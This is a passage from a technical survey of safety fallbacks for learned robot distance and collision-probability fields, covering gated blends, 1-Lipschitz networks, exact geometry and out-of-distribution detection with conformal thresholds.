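An autonomous car has to avoid obstacles whose position, orientation and size it knows only roughly. In *Safe and Efficient Path Planning under Uncertainty via Deep Collision Probability Fields*, Herrmann, Zach and colleagues (2024) adapted the gate to this problem. Their network estimates the probability that the car overlaps an obstacle, given the car's position and the spread of the sensor's errors. This probability has no exact formula even for two rectangles with Gaussian errors. Random sampling can estimate it, but a single estimate of a small probability may take millions of samples. The researchers therefore did the sampling in advance, producing a billion labelled examples in 80 hours on one computer, and trained the network on them.

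Let D be the distance between the car and the obstacle's estimated centre. The estimate is

p = (1 − σ₁)·(1 − σ₂)·f + σ₁

σ₁ = sigmoid(α₁·(ρ₁ − D))

σ₂ = sigmoid(α₂·(D − ρ₂))

Close to the obstacle, the first gate σ₁ is near 1, so p is near 1 whatever f is. Far away, σ₁ is near 0 and the second gate σ₂ is near 1, which removes f and leaves p near 0. In between, both gates are near 0 and p is roughly f. For example, let ρ₁ be 1 m, ρ₂ be 6 m, both α values be 4, and f be 0.3 everywhere. Then p is 0.99 at the obstacle's centre, 0.30 at 4 m and 0.000002 at 9 m. (One sentence in the paper has the second gate pushing the probability to 0 close to the obstacle, but the equations and the rest of the text put this far away.)

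As in ReDSDF, a smaller network computes the gates' settings, but with two improvements. Herrmann and colleagues keep both α values between 1 and 21, so neither gate can fade out. They also give the smaller network the car's direction from the obstacle but not its distance, so α and ρ are constant along any straight line away from the obstacle, and the switch to 0 has to complete. As in ReDSDF, a penalty makes the fallbacks take over early, here by pulling ρ₁ and ρ₂ together to narrow the ring where the learned estimate applies.

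The fallback probability of 1 near the obstacle is conservative, while the fallback of 0 far away is the most permissive value possible. The value of 0 is nearly correct if ρ₂ is large enough, but if the second gate switches too early, the car treats a real risk as zero.

Herrmann and colleagues trained ten such networks. A planner can use their average, their maximum, or the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around the average, which rises when the networks disagree. The researchers used the upper end to get conservative estimates. Such an ensemble can also serve as a novelty score, but this one is limited because the gates make all ten networks return almost 0 far from the obstacle, so the upper end of the interval is almost 0 there too.

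### Accuracy and planning with the probability field

Herrmann and colleagues measured accuracy by counting how often the ensemble's average fell within the 95% confidence interval of the sampled label. The intervals are about ±0.0001 for probabilities below 1% and about ±0.01 for those above 10%.

| Hidden layers × units | Labels below 1% | Labels from 1% to 10% | Labels above 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
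| 3 × 128 | 66.6% | 60.3% | 90.7% | 72.3% |
| 3 × 512 | 40.8% | 56.9% | 88.8% | 59.4% |
| 4 × 512 | 75.8% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 79.9% |
| 4 × 1024 | 76.1% | 66.7% | 93.5% | 79.0% |
| 5 × 1024 | 77.1% | 72.3% | 94.7% | 81.2% |
| 6 × 1024 | 78.0% | 74.8% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 7 × 1024 | 75.8% | 69.8% | 94.8% | 80.0% |

The labels are estimates, so even a perfect model would score only about 95%. For probabilities above 10%, the best network is therefore as good as this test can detect. It does worse on small probabilities, which matter most because the strictest limit in the planning tests is 0.1%. The table doesn't show whether the misses were too high or too low. On paths through a narrow gap, where the planner used the ensemble's confidence interval, every estimate outside the reference interval was too high, which is the safe direction.

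The test set was a random tenth of the same billion examples, so these scores don't measure performance with unfamiliar distances, obstacle sizes or sensor errors.

Herrmann and colleagues then used the field to plan paths, limiting the collision probability at each step to 0.1%. On 100 problems with static obstacles, their planner found no path in 23, while two planners that estimate the probability by sampling found none in 30 and 47. On 250 problems with moving obstacles, the learned-field planner failed on 151 and the sampling planners on 158 and 192. The sampling planners fail more often partly because they treat a position as unsafe if they reach their sample limit without a clear result. The learned field always returns a number, so it avoids these extra failures but lacks the protection of that cautious default.

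In an overtaking test with an oncoming car, the planner stayed within its limit in all 150 runs, 50 each at limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. It became more cautious as the limit tightened and gave up on overtaking in zero, three and five runs respectively. A small demonstration with two real robots also had no collisions. These are good results for the whole system on the kind of traffic it was built for.

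### Unfamiliar inputs close to the object

Neither paper separately measures what the fallback contributes. One could do this by training the same network with and without gates and comparing the two on points beyond the training range. Herrmann and colleagues varied the network size and the amount of data but kept the gates in every version, and Liu and colleagues report no version of ReDSDF without its formula. Support for the fallback therefore comes from the equations and plots, which are fairly convincing for points far from the object.

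Close to the object, ReDSDF has no fallback for unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues trained the human version on 10,000 recorded body poses. If a person twists into a pose unlike any of these with a hand 30 cm from the robot, the hand is still close enough to the pelvis that the gate gives the network nearly all the weight. The gate also receives the pose as an input, so it could in principle treat unfamiliar poses differently, but it never learns to because the training data contains none.

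Pose can be a large source of error. *Implicit Articulated Robot Morphology Modeling with Configuration Space Neural Signed Distance Functions* (2023) notes that in earlier networks that take joint angles as input, errors grow considerably along the chain of joints. The hand is at the end of that chain and is often the part closest to an obstacle. Li and colleagues' segment-by-segment field avoids this problem without a gate, because it breaks an unfamiliar pose of the whole arm into distance queries on single segments, which are similar to those seen in training.

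The probability field has a similar weakness with unusually large sensor errors. Suppose another car of the same size is 10 m away and the error in its position has a standard deviation of 5 m in each direction. The true probability of overlap is then between 2% and 3%, at least 20 times the strictest limit. The training data included spreads only up to about 1.4. If ρ₂ stays at 6 m, the second gate returns a probability close to 0. The smaller network takes the spread as an input and may move ρ₂ outwards, but it is extrapolating at this spread. If the other car is only 4 m away, the field's value comes from f, which is also extrapolating.

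The planner could catch this case by checking the five numbers that describe the sensor errors against the ranges the designers chose, and treating any value outside its range as unsafe. Body poses are harder to check, because 10,000 examples don't fill a simple box in the space of joint angles.

### Recent fields without a fallback

Much recent work measures distance in configuration space, where each point is one setting of all the robot's joints. For an obstacle at point p, the distance is the smallest change in joint angles that would bring the arm into contact with p. Joint angles and the arm's reach are both limited, so designers can try to cover all relevant inputs with training data. Four such distance fields from 2025 and 2026 have no fallback formula and handle the network's errors in other ways.

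One way is to keep unfamiliar inputs away from the network. *Fast and Safe Trajectory Optimization for Mobile Manipulators* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds a field for an arm on a moving base, which can in principle drive anywhere. It expresses the obstacle points relative to the base before each query, so a table 50 m from the starting point gives the network the same input as one next to the starting point, provided the base is in the same position relative to each table. It also drops obstacle points beyond a certain range of the planned base position. This works like the far gate in the probability field, since a distant obstacle imposes no constraint, but here the designers choose the range.

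To allow for the network's errors, Li, Song and colleagues require every distance to exceed a fixed margin. They acknowledge that a margin that is too small may not cover the errors, while one that is too large can make narrow passages impassable.

A second field shows how hard it is to choose such a margin. Long, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Configuration-Space Barriers for Manipulation Planning and Control*, report an average error of 0.041 radians on held-out data, about 2.3 degrees. Their planner's margin of 0.05 exceeds that average. But the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, is 0.073, so errors larger than the margin can't be very rare. They may be concentrated far from contact, where they would matter less, but the averages don't show where they occur.

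For control, Long and colleagues vary the controller's caution with the input. They run the network several times with randomly chosen units switched off, collect the distances and slopes for all the obstacle points, and keep the ten most worrying samples. The controller then picks a motion that satisfies the safety constraint with at least 90% probability, even if the true distribution differs somewhat from the samples. The robot stays farther from obstacles when the runs give different results. This resembles a gate that shifts gradually towards caution, but the cautious answer still comes from the same network.

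In 50 simulated trials with a six-jointed arm and moving obstacles, this filter raised the success rate from 70% to 100% compared with a plain filter. With static obstacles, the rate rose from 88% to 100%. The arm also strayed further from its planned path, averaging 0.52 instead of 0.33 with moving obstacles. Long and colleagues didn't test a plain filter with a larger fixed margin, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from adapting to the input and how much from being more cautious everywhere.

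Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say in *CSSDF-Net* that their field generalises within the spatial bounds it learned, and they leave uncertainty-aware training and more conservative margins to future work. On a seven-jointed arm, optimising a path for length and smoothness without a safety term gave a collision risk of 15.1%. Adding the learned field lowered the risk to 0.56%. The path before optimisation was longer and jerkier, but its risk was only 0.27%. When the arm had to react to moving obstacles, the risk ranged from 0.62% to 4.83%, depending on how far ahead the controller planned.

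Chen and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 8.4% close to the boundary between free and colliding poses, where a false positive is a free pose that the network labels as a collision. They give no rate for the dangerous error, a colliding pose that the network labels as free.

*Feasibility Distance Fields for Heterogeneous Constraints in Robot Configuration Space* (Cui, Pu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from collisions to other limits, such as the torque a joint can supply. If an exact field gives a distance of 0.2 radians, every joint motion shorter than that is safe. The learned field only approximates this. In simulated tests with moving obstacles, it had the wrong sign in under 2% of cases. Cui and colleagues found errors where two boundaries are equally near and where the training data included few samples of a boundary.

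They also checked how fast the learned distance changes as the joints move. The ideal slope is 1, and the averages were between 0.994 and 0.998. However, this check can't rule out the dangerous error of overestimating the distance, because a field with the right slope everywhere can still be too high by a constant.

### Exact geometry instead of a learned field

Engineers turned to learned distance fields largely because exact calculations were too slow, but that reason has weakened. Ga and Choi rewrote the exact distance calculation for flat polygons so that a graphics processor can handle many pairs at once. For 15 robot positions and 100 obstacles, their method took 2.2 ms, a learned field called NPField took 3.4 ms, and a classical exact algorithm took 8.0 ms. For one position and one obstacle, the classical algorithm was by far the fastest, at 0.014 ms. The comparison with NPField is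 slightly uneven because NPField returns a repulsive force field rather than a distance and its time includes processing an image of the map.

An exact method has no training data, so no polygon can fall outside it, and the method needs neither a gate nor a novelty score. Where it is fast enough, there is little reason to use a learned field. Ga and Choi's method handles only two-dimensional shapes, though, which suits a wheeled robot but not an arm reaching around a person. In three dimensions, shortcuts can also make the distances inexact. Li and colleagues tested a common shortcut, which takes the distance to the nearest corner of a coarse mesh. The mesh followed the arm's shape more closely than a set of spheres did, but the distances were still inaccurate and noisy.

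Exact geometry doesn't directly help with computing a collision probability, where the slow part is averaging over possible obstacles. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that their field could identify promising regions, which a planner could then verify by sampling. This looks fast enough to be practical. At the 0.1% limit, the faster of their two sampling methods took about 9 ms per position on average, so checking a finished path of 15 positions would take around 0.14 seconds. An error in the learned field would then mostly cause delays, because the planner would reject the path and search again.

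## Networks that cannot overstate the distance to danger

A blend like ReDSDF's overstates distance if its network does, and ordinary training doesn't prevent that. Designers can instead limit how fast the network's output changes with position. True distance has such a limit, since a point that moves 10 cm can't get more than 10 cm farther from an object. A network with the same limit can't overstate the distance to the surface it has learned, even far outside its training data.

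The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. A function is 1-Lipschitz if this constant is at most 1, so that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖ for any two points. Suppose f is 1-Lipschitz and zero on an object's surface, and p is the surface point nearest to x. Then

f(x) = f(x) − f(p), because f(p) = 0

f(x) − f(p) ≤ ‖x − p‖, because f is 1-Lipschitz

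and ‖x − p‖ is the true distance. The proof makes no reference to training data, so the bound holds at points that no one sampled, without a gate or a novelty score.

### Building the limit into the layers

A chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz, because no step can enlarge a difference between two inputs. Coiffier and Béthune (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields*, chained 20 layers of the form

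x → x − 2·W·T⁻¹·ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Training determines W and b. T is a diagonal matrix, computed partly from W, that keeps the layer from stretching distances. If x is a single number, the layer folds the number line, with slope 1 where the ReLU is off and 1 − 2 = −1 where it is on. The final layer takes a weighted sum and divides it by the length of the weight vector, so it can't stretch distances either.

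The limit alone isn't enough, since a network that always outputs zero also satisfies it. Coiffier and Béthune therefore use the hinge-Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss, which pushes the output to change as fast as the limit allows. It needs only a label y for each training point, +1 outside the object and −1 inside, and averages

−y·f(x) + λ·max(0, m − y·f(x))

The first term rewards high values outside and low values inside. An ordinary network could reduce this term indefinitely by scaling up its output, but a 1-Lipschitz network's output can increase away from the surface with a slope of at most 1, and at that slope it equals the distance. The second term holds the surface in place by penalising points that are on the wrong side or have values within m of zero.

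Coiffier and Béthune proved that if no training points lie within m of the surface, the ideal solution equals the true distance everywhere farther away in the training region. Within m of the surface, it is off by at most 2m. They used m = 0.01 for objects scaled to fit a box of side 1. A trained network only approximates this solution, but it is still 1-Lipschitz.

### Penalties that encourage the limit

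A more common approach is an eikonal penalty, which measures how far the slope is from 1 at sampled points and adds the average to the loss. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) used one in *PoseShield* to learn which human poses make the body intersect itself. They proved that if the slope differs from 1 by ε on average, it differs by more than δ in at most ε/δ of the sampled space. With an average of 0.01, the slope could be off by more than 0.1 in up to 10% of that space. The result doesn't limit how steep the function is in that 10%, and it doesn't apply outside the sampled region.

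Coiffier and Béthune compared their network with earlier kinds of network on a model of a handle. Their training points came from a cube of side 2, and they tested all the networks on 100,000 points from a ball of radius 30, only about seven of which would have fallen inside the cube. Theirs was the only network that never overstated the distance. This is strong evidence about unfamiliar positions, although they measured each network against its own learned surface rather than the original handle.

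When a network has no built-in limit, designers have to measure how much it overestimates distance and subtract a margin. *Funnel planning and control for manipulators using neural Signed Configuration Distance Functions* checked 10,000 regions of joint space that its network predicted to be collision-free and found collisions in 6% of them. Its planner therefore subtracts a margin of 0.061 radians, the 99.9% error figure given earlier. This margin is reasonable for obstacles like the 100 spheres in the test, but it isn't guaranteed to be large enough for others.

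### A misplaced surface

The proof assumes that f is zero on the real surface, but a trained network is zero on the surface it has learned. *Strictly Conservative Neural Distance Fields* shows how much a small difference between the two surfaces can matter. A network trained with Coiffier and Béthune's method wrongly put only 796 of 5 million test points (0.016%) outside the object, yet it overstated the distance at 17% of the points. If the learned surface of a hand leaves out the tip of a finger, the network's estimate can be too large wherever that tip is the nearest part of the hand.

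The Lipschitz limit still bounds this error. If p is now the nearest point on the real surface, then f(x) ≤ f(p) + ‖x − p‖, so the overestimate at x is at most f(p). A designer can therefore test the network on the real surface alone and subtract the largest value found from its output.

The limit also covers the gaps between test points. Suppose every point on the surface is within 2 mm of a test point, and the largest value at the test points is 3 mm. Then f can't exceed 5 mm anywhere on the surface, so f minus 5 mm never overstates the distance anywhere in space. A finite test near the object therefore covers positions arbitrarily far away, which is a big advantage over an ordinary network. But the test requires an accurate model of the object, which engineers have for their own robot but usually not for a person or a cluttered room.

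With sensor data, the learned surface can be far from the real one. In *Surface Reconstruction from Range Scans Under Visibility Constraints*, Lenain, Boyer and Ponce (2026) reconstructed a sofa from an iPad's laser scans. Their adaptation of Coiffier and Béthune's method to such scans had an average depth error of 11.3 cm, and about 17% of the reference rays missed its surface. Their own method, which also uses 1-Lipschitz layers but fits the measured depth along each laser ray, had an average error of 2.1 cm, and fewer than 1% of the rays missed.

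A network that takes the pose as an input can also misplace the surface when the pose is unfamiliar. For a robot arm, designers could avoid this by learning a separate 1-Lipschitz field for each rigid segment and using exact geometry for the joints. Li and colleagues took this segment-by-segment approach with polynomials. The smallest of the segments' bounds would then be valid in every pose, provided each segment's surface was right. The approach suits a human body less well because the body doesn't divide as neatly into rigid parts.

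### Loose bounds

A 1-Lipschitz network has a maximum slope but no minimum, so it can greatly underestimate distances, as Lenain and colleagues found. They drew balls around points along each scanner ray, using the network's output at each point as the radius. The slope limit guarantees that no learned surface lies inside any of these balls. The balls covered 72% to 88% of the free space around the test objects, depending on the errors in the scans. The uncovered share also depends on where the rays passed.

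To reduce the slack, they divide the output by the steepest slope found at 32,000 sampled points. They acknowledge that this removes the formal guarantee, because the sample can miss the steepest point.

Adding fine detail causes a similar problem. In *First-Hit Photoconsistency for Neural Surface Reconstruction* (2026), the same researchers give the network sine and cosine waves of the coordinates at six frequencies. This raises the maximum possible slope to √(1 + (4⁶ − 1)/3), or about 37. Dividing the output by 37 would restore the guarantee, but a surface 37 cm away could then appear to be 1 cm away. They again divide by a measured slope instead, and in tests on 100,000 camera rays per model, no overestimate carried a ray past the surface. This is good evidence for scenes like those tested, but it again depends on samples, which the original bound did not.

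A cautious distance estimate can still produce few false alarms. Bartelt and colleagues tested their analytic formula on 500,000 random placements of pairs of regular solids. It reported a collision between solids more than 0.1 mm apart in about 0.7% of cases, and between solids more than 10 cm apart in under 0.2%. Similar figures for learned bounds would help designers judge whether the guarantee is worth the false alarms.

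### Joining two bounds

If two estimates can't exceed the true distance, neither can the larger of them. A designer can therefore combine a learned bound f with the bounding-sphere formula:

d(x) = max(f(x), ‖x − x_c‖ − r)

where x_c is the object's centre and r its bounding radius. For the 2 m bar, suppose the learned bound is 10% too small. At 1.2 m beside the bar it gives 1.08 m, while the sphere formula gives 0.2 m, so the learned bound applies. At 30 m the learned bound gives 27 m and the sphere formula 29 m, so the sphere formula takes over. The switch happens without any estimate of how familiar the point is.

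A weighted average of two lower bounds is also a lower bound, but it is never higher than their maximum. Coiffier and Béthune note that the maximum of two 1-Lipschitz functions is itself 1-Lipschitz. Taking the maximum also avoids the dip that smooth blending can create, because if both bounds rise as the robot moves away, so does their maximum.

For several objects, the designer takes the smallest of their bounds, since the nearest object determines the clearance. Inigo Quilez, who writes about computer graphics, notes that combining exact distances with minimum and maximum operations can give a lower bound instead of the exact distance. This error is safe for collision avoidance because a lower bound never overstates the clearance.

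Taking the maximum of the two estimates is dangerous if either lacks a guarantee, because an overestimate larger than the other value becomes the result. If an ordinary network returns 5 m for an obstacle 20 cm away, the combined estimate is 5 m even when the sphere bound is correct. This method therefore suits networks with a verified bound, and other networks still need a gate.

### The rule outside the box

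For a point outside the training cube, Li and colleagues add its distance a to the cube and the distance b from there to the arm, a sum that errs in the unsafe direction. A small change to the formula reverses the error. The cube is convex and contains the whole arm segment. Seen from the nearest point on the cube, every part of the segment is therefore at an angle of at least 90° to the outside point. By Pythagoras, the true distance is at least √(a² + b²). In the earlier example, where a was 30 cm and b was 50 cm, the options compare as follows:

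| Estimate | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 80 cm | too large |
| True distance | 72 cm | none |
| √(a² + b²) | 58 cm | too small |
| a alone | 30 cm | too small |

The sum overstates the distance by at most 41%, when a and b are equal and at right angles. The square root is a valid bound as long as the learned distance b isn't too large, and it takes almost no extra computation. The last row is close to the default in pytorch_volumetric, a library that stores distances on a grid. According to its PyPI page, it compares points outside the grid with the object's bounding box. This is safe but ignores the space between the box and the object.

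The sum caused no collisions in Li and colleagues' 100 simulated runs with two arms. The controller sometimes found no permissible motion, but the arms never collided when it found one. The safety threshold was 5 cm, and a point that close is usually inside the cube, where the rule doesn't apply.

### Distances between joint positions

True distances in joint space take a lot of computation, which makes a loss that needs only collision labels attractive. Zheng and Li (2026), in *Co-SDF*, trained a network with the same type of layers on poses that a collision checker had labelled. They first convert the joint angles into the positions of control points along the arm, so that the network doesn't have to learn the arm's geometry. They add an eikonal penalty to keep the slopes from becoming too small.

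In a test with a two-joint arm moving in a plane with two obstacles, the 1-Lipschitz network and two ordinary networks all classified about 98% to 99% of poses correctly. But the rank correlation between output and true distance was 0.94 for the 1-Lipschitz network and only 0.57 and 0.66 for the others. Accuracy on collision labels is therefore a poor measure of whether a network has learned distance.

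On a seven-jointed Franka arm, the network's rank correlation was about 0.95, and its accuracy was 96.7% with 10 obstacles and 95.7% with 20. It labelled roughly 3% to 5% of the colliding poses as free. Zheng and Li found that errors near the boundary made it a poor replacement for a collision checker. It was much better at helping an optimiser improve a path, succeeding on 97 of 100 problems with 10 obstacles, against 79 for the best alternative. Each new scene requires about an hour and a half of retraining.

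The network is 1-Lipschitz in the positions of the control points, not in the joint angles, so its output is not a guaranteed distance in radians, even to its own learned boundary. Suppose three control points are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 m from the shoulder's axis. Turning the shoulder moves their combined position vector at √(0.3² + 0.6² + 0.9²), or about 1.12 m per radian. The output can then change by up to 1.12 per radian, so a value of 0.2 doesn't guarantee 0.2 radians of free movement. Dividing the output by the largest such rate over all joint motions would give a valid but looser bound in radians.

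### When distance doesn't measure danger

Even an exact distance to an obstacle is not enough to determine whether a robot can avoid it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that distance constraints ignore how fast a robot is moving and how quickly it can brake or turn. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 25 cm to stop from 1 m/s but a full metre from 2 m/s, so a clearance of 50 cm is enough only at the lower speed. In this example, the designer can increase the required clearance with the square of the speed.

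Text has no obvious measure of distance to danger. Counting the words that differ between two messages works poorly because changing "never" to "always" can turn a safety warning into dangerous advice. Many harmless messages are therefore one word away from a harmful one. A valid lower bound on their distance to harm can't exceed 1, so it hardly distinguishes a safe message from a borderline one. Certificates for text classifiers, which guarantee that changing a few words won't change the label, face the same difficulty. Distance between a language model's internal representations might track meaning better, but only if the model already separates harmful from harmless text, including text unlike its training data.

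## Detecting inputs outside the training data

A distance field can use the distance from the object as its novelty score. No physical quantity measures how far a camera image, a body pose or a sentence is from the training data, so designers have to compute a score for them. Most scores are density estimates, distances between a network's features, disagreement among several networks, or errors in predicting another network's features. The gate compares the score with a threshold, which designers usually set using only familiar inputs.

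### Density and feature distance

Designers can fit a probability model to the training inputs and use −log p(x) as a novelty score, where p(x) is the model's density at the input x. The score is high where training inputs are rare.

A detector can fit a probability density to the training data and give inputs with lower density a higher novelty score. This can work for a few sensor readings but fail badly for inputs with many dimensions. Suppose each input has 1,000 independent features, all following a standard normal distribution. The density is highest where every feature is zero, but a typical input lies about 32 units (√1000) from that point, and almost none come close to it. If a broken sensor returns all zeros, the input gets the lowest possible novelty score despite being unlike anything in the training data.

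Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, raise a more basic problem. The odds that an input is novel depend on the ratio p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar), and a density model estimates only the denominator. In their example, familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and novel values one around 2, both with standard deviation 1. An exact density model of the familiar values gives −2 and 2 the same novelty score. It scores a random novel value above a random familiar one 86% of the time. A model wrongly centred far to the left does so 92% of the time, because it gives larger values higher novelty scores.

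A more accurate density model can therefore be a worse detector. Li, Lu and colleagues also found this with the features of an image classifier. Detection improved steadily as they made the density model fit the familiar images less well. The percentage in the example, written as a fraction, is a standard measure called AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Feature distance uses a network that has already learned to classify the familiar inputs. Before choosing a class, the network turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, and inputs of the same class tend to have similar ones. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new input's features are from the nearest class:

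M(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the feature vector, μ_c is its average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely features vary around their class averages. A shift adds more to M(x) in a direction where familiar inputs vary little. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a shift of 5 adds 25 in the first and only 0.25 in the second. The detector in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes this distance at every layer and combines the results with learned weights.

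### Disagreement and prediction error

Disagreement within an ensemble, such as the ten networks of the collision probability field, can also serve as a novelty score, because training pushes the networks towards the same answers on familiar inputs but constrains them much less on unfamiliar ones.

To use it this way, designers have to separate two reasons for an uncertain prediction. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which more training data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome itself, such as a message that half of all human reviewers would label harmful. More data wouldn't settle that case, and a prediction of 50% is correct. The following formula isolates the epistemic part:

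disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

The entropy H of a prediction is 0 bits when the prediction is certain and 1 bit when it is split evenly between two answers. Suppose two harm classifiers judge the same message.

| Probabilities of harm | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0% and 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

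The average prediction is 50% in both rows, but the classifiers disagree with each other only in the second. An ordinary threshold on the probability of harm can handle the first message, but a gate should send the second to the fallback. Seo and colleagues use a version of this formula for continuous predictions in their robot's safety filter, because the plain variance of an ensemble's predictions combines noise in the data with uncertainty from too little training data.

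Li, Lu and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty concerns the model's parameters, not whether the input is novel. With enough familiar data, this uncertainty vanishes even for novel inputs. They demonstrated this with a Bayesian final layer, which represents many possible versions of a classifier's last step. The layer became worse at detecting images of other things as they added training images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. The argument is probably weaker for ensembles of large networks trained from scratch, because their predictions can match on all the familiar data and still differ elsewhere, although they aren't guaranteed to differ.

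Feature-prediction error needs only one additional network. The designer freezes a target network T, trains a predictor P to reproduce T's features on familiar inputs, and uses the remaining error as the score:

u(x) = ‖P(x) − T(x)‖²

P's error in predicting T's output should be small on inputs like those P trained on and larger on others. Noisy labels don't affect this error, because T always gives the same output for the same input. But P must not generalise too well, because if it became an exact copy of T, the error would be zero everywhere, including on inputs unlike the training data.

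This method comes from random network distillation, in which T has random weights and a learning agent earns a reward for reaching states with a high error. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) turned the reward into a penalty and took T's features from a trained reward model. When they used the penalty to help choose among 512 answers to school maths problems, the chosen answer was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 74.9% for random features at the same penalty weight. Features relevant to the task seem to make a better target.

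### Setting the threshold with familiar data

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a threshold that limits false alarms. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes, the designer collects n familiar inputs that played no part in training and sorts their novelty scores. For a false alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is the score with rank

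⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 familiar examples and a target of 5%, the rank is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the gate flags any input that scores above the 190th smallest score.

This works because a new familiar input is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in a ranking with the 199 examples. Its score exceeds the 190th only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. The argument holds for any network and any distribution of scores. A lower target requires more examples, with at least 999 needed for 0.1%.

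*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) expresses the same calculation as a p-value. The p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k is the number of the n examples that score at least as high as the new input. An input that outscores all but three of the 199 examples has a p-value of 4/200, or 0.02, so the gate flags it at the 5% level.

Calibration does not guarantee that the gate will catch novel inputs. If the designer replaced the novelty score with a random number, the gate would still flag 5% of inputs, whether familiar or novel. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) states this limit. In its tests on artificial data with at most five dimensions, the false alarm rate was between 4.9% and 5.2% for a 5% target. The method also excluded at least 93.6% of the points outside the familiar region, but this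 result is not guaranteed beyond the shapes tested.

The 5% false alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets a designer might have collected. Bates and colleagues warn that someone with an unlucky set can get too many false alarms for as long as the system runs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the standard deviation of the true rate as √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)), which is 1.5 percentage points for α = 0.05 and n = 199 calibration examples. The true rate exceeds 5% for nearly half of all possible sets of this size and 8% for about one in 25.

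A stricter threshold solves this, and *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure for finding one that meets the target with a chosen probability. In the example, using the 194th smallest score instead of the 190th keeps the true rate at or below 5% for about 94% of calibration sets. The average rate falls to 3%, but the gate misses more novel inputs.

An acceptable overall false alarm rate can hide a high rate for one group. If a tenth of all messages are in one language, the gate could wrongly flag half of them and still meet a 5% target. Designers can prevent this by calibrating a separate threshold for each language. When novel inputs are rare, most alarms are also likely to be false. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are novel, a 5% false alarm rate produces about 5,000 false alarms, so 98% of alarms would be false even if the gate caught every novel input.

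The guarantee also assumes that future familiar inputs follow the same distribution as the calibration examples. A threshold calibrated on morning photographs may not hold for afternoon ones. Designers can recalibrate with recent inputs, but someone has to label at least some of them. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that unlabelled data isn't enough to distinguish a drift in familiar inputs from an influx of novel ones. Automatic recalibration without labels could therefore raise the threshold until the gate accepts the novel inputs it should catch.

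### Novel inputs with familiar features

A network learns features that help with its task, and these may not distinguish novel inputs from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The training task did not require separating dogs from cats, so the features the classifier computed for the two overlapped almost completely. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

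Larger image classifiers missed novel images for a second reason. Their features often did contain useful differences, but the distance also counted many irrelevant ones. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, finding those directions required the novel images, and the best directions for one set of novel images made detection worse on others.

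A classifier's own uncertainty is another common score, but it can be high for familiar inputs and low for novel ones. Classifiers are unsure about familiar photographs that show several objects, because these have no single correct label. Uncertainty scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6 at telling such photographs from novel ones. Classifiers are also confident about many novel images. Across 14 models, with thresholds that flagged 5% of familiar images, uncertainty scores missed over 60% of novel ones on average.

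Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some errors, because a classifier can misjudge a familiar borderline case. It would also flag inputs that the classifier may classify correctly, such as photographs from a new camera, and sending all of those to the fallback would waste the model's ability to generalise. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that simple scores based on the predicted probabilities were best at finding misclassified images, while the best scores for finding novel images varied with the network and the type of novelty. A gate for a safety function needs to catch errors above all, so a designer shouldn't choose its score only by how well it detects novelty.

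### When detection is learnable

Some of these failures come from particular scores, but any method is also limited in what it can learn from familiar data alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, extending a 2022 conference paper) defines detection as learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the best achievable for every kind of novel data under consideration as the amount of familiar data grows.

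"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (Fang et al., 2022) proves that detection isn't learnable if the novel data can be anything at all. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input can be either familiar or novel. The best decision then depends on how common novel inputs are, and the familiar data contain no information about that. Even without overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are 256^10,000 possible greyscale images of only 100 by 100 pixels.

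Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that ruling out overlap between familiar and novel inputs isn't enough to make OOD detection learnable, even with no restriction on the type of detector. Any finite sample leaves gaps between its points, and the sample doesn't determine whether inputs in those gaps are familiar or novel.

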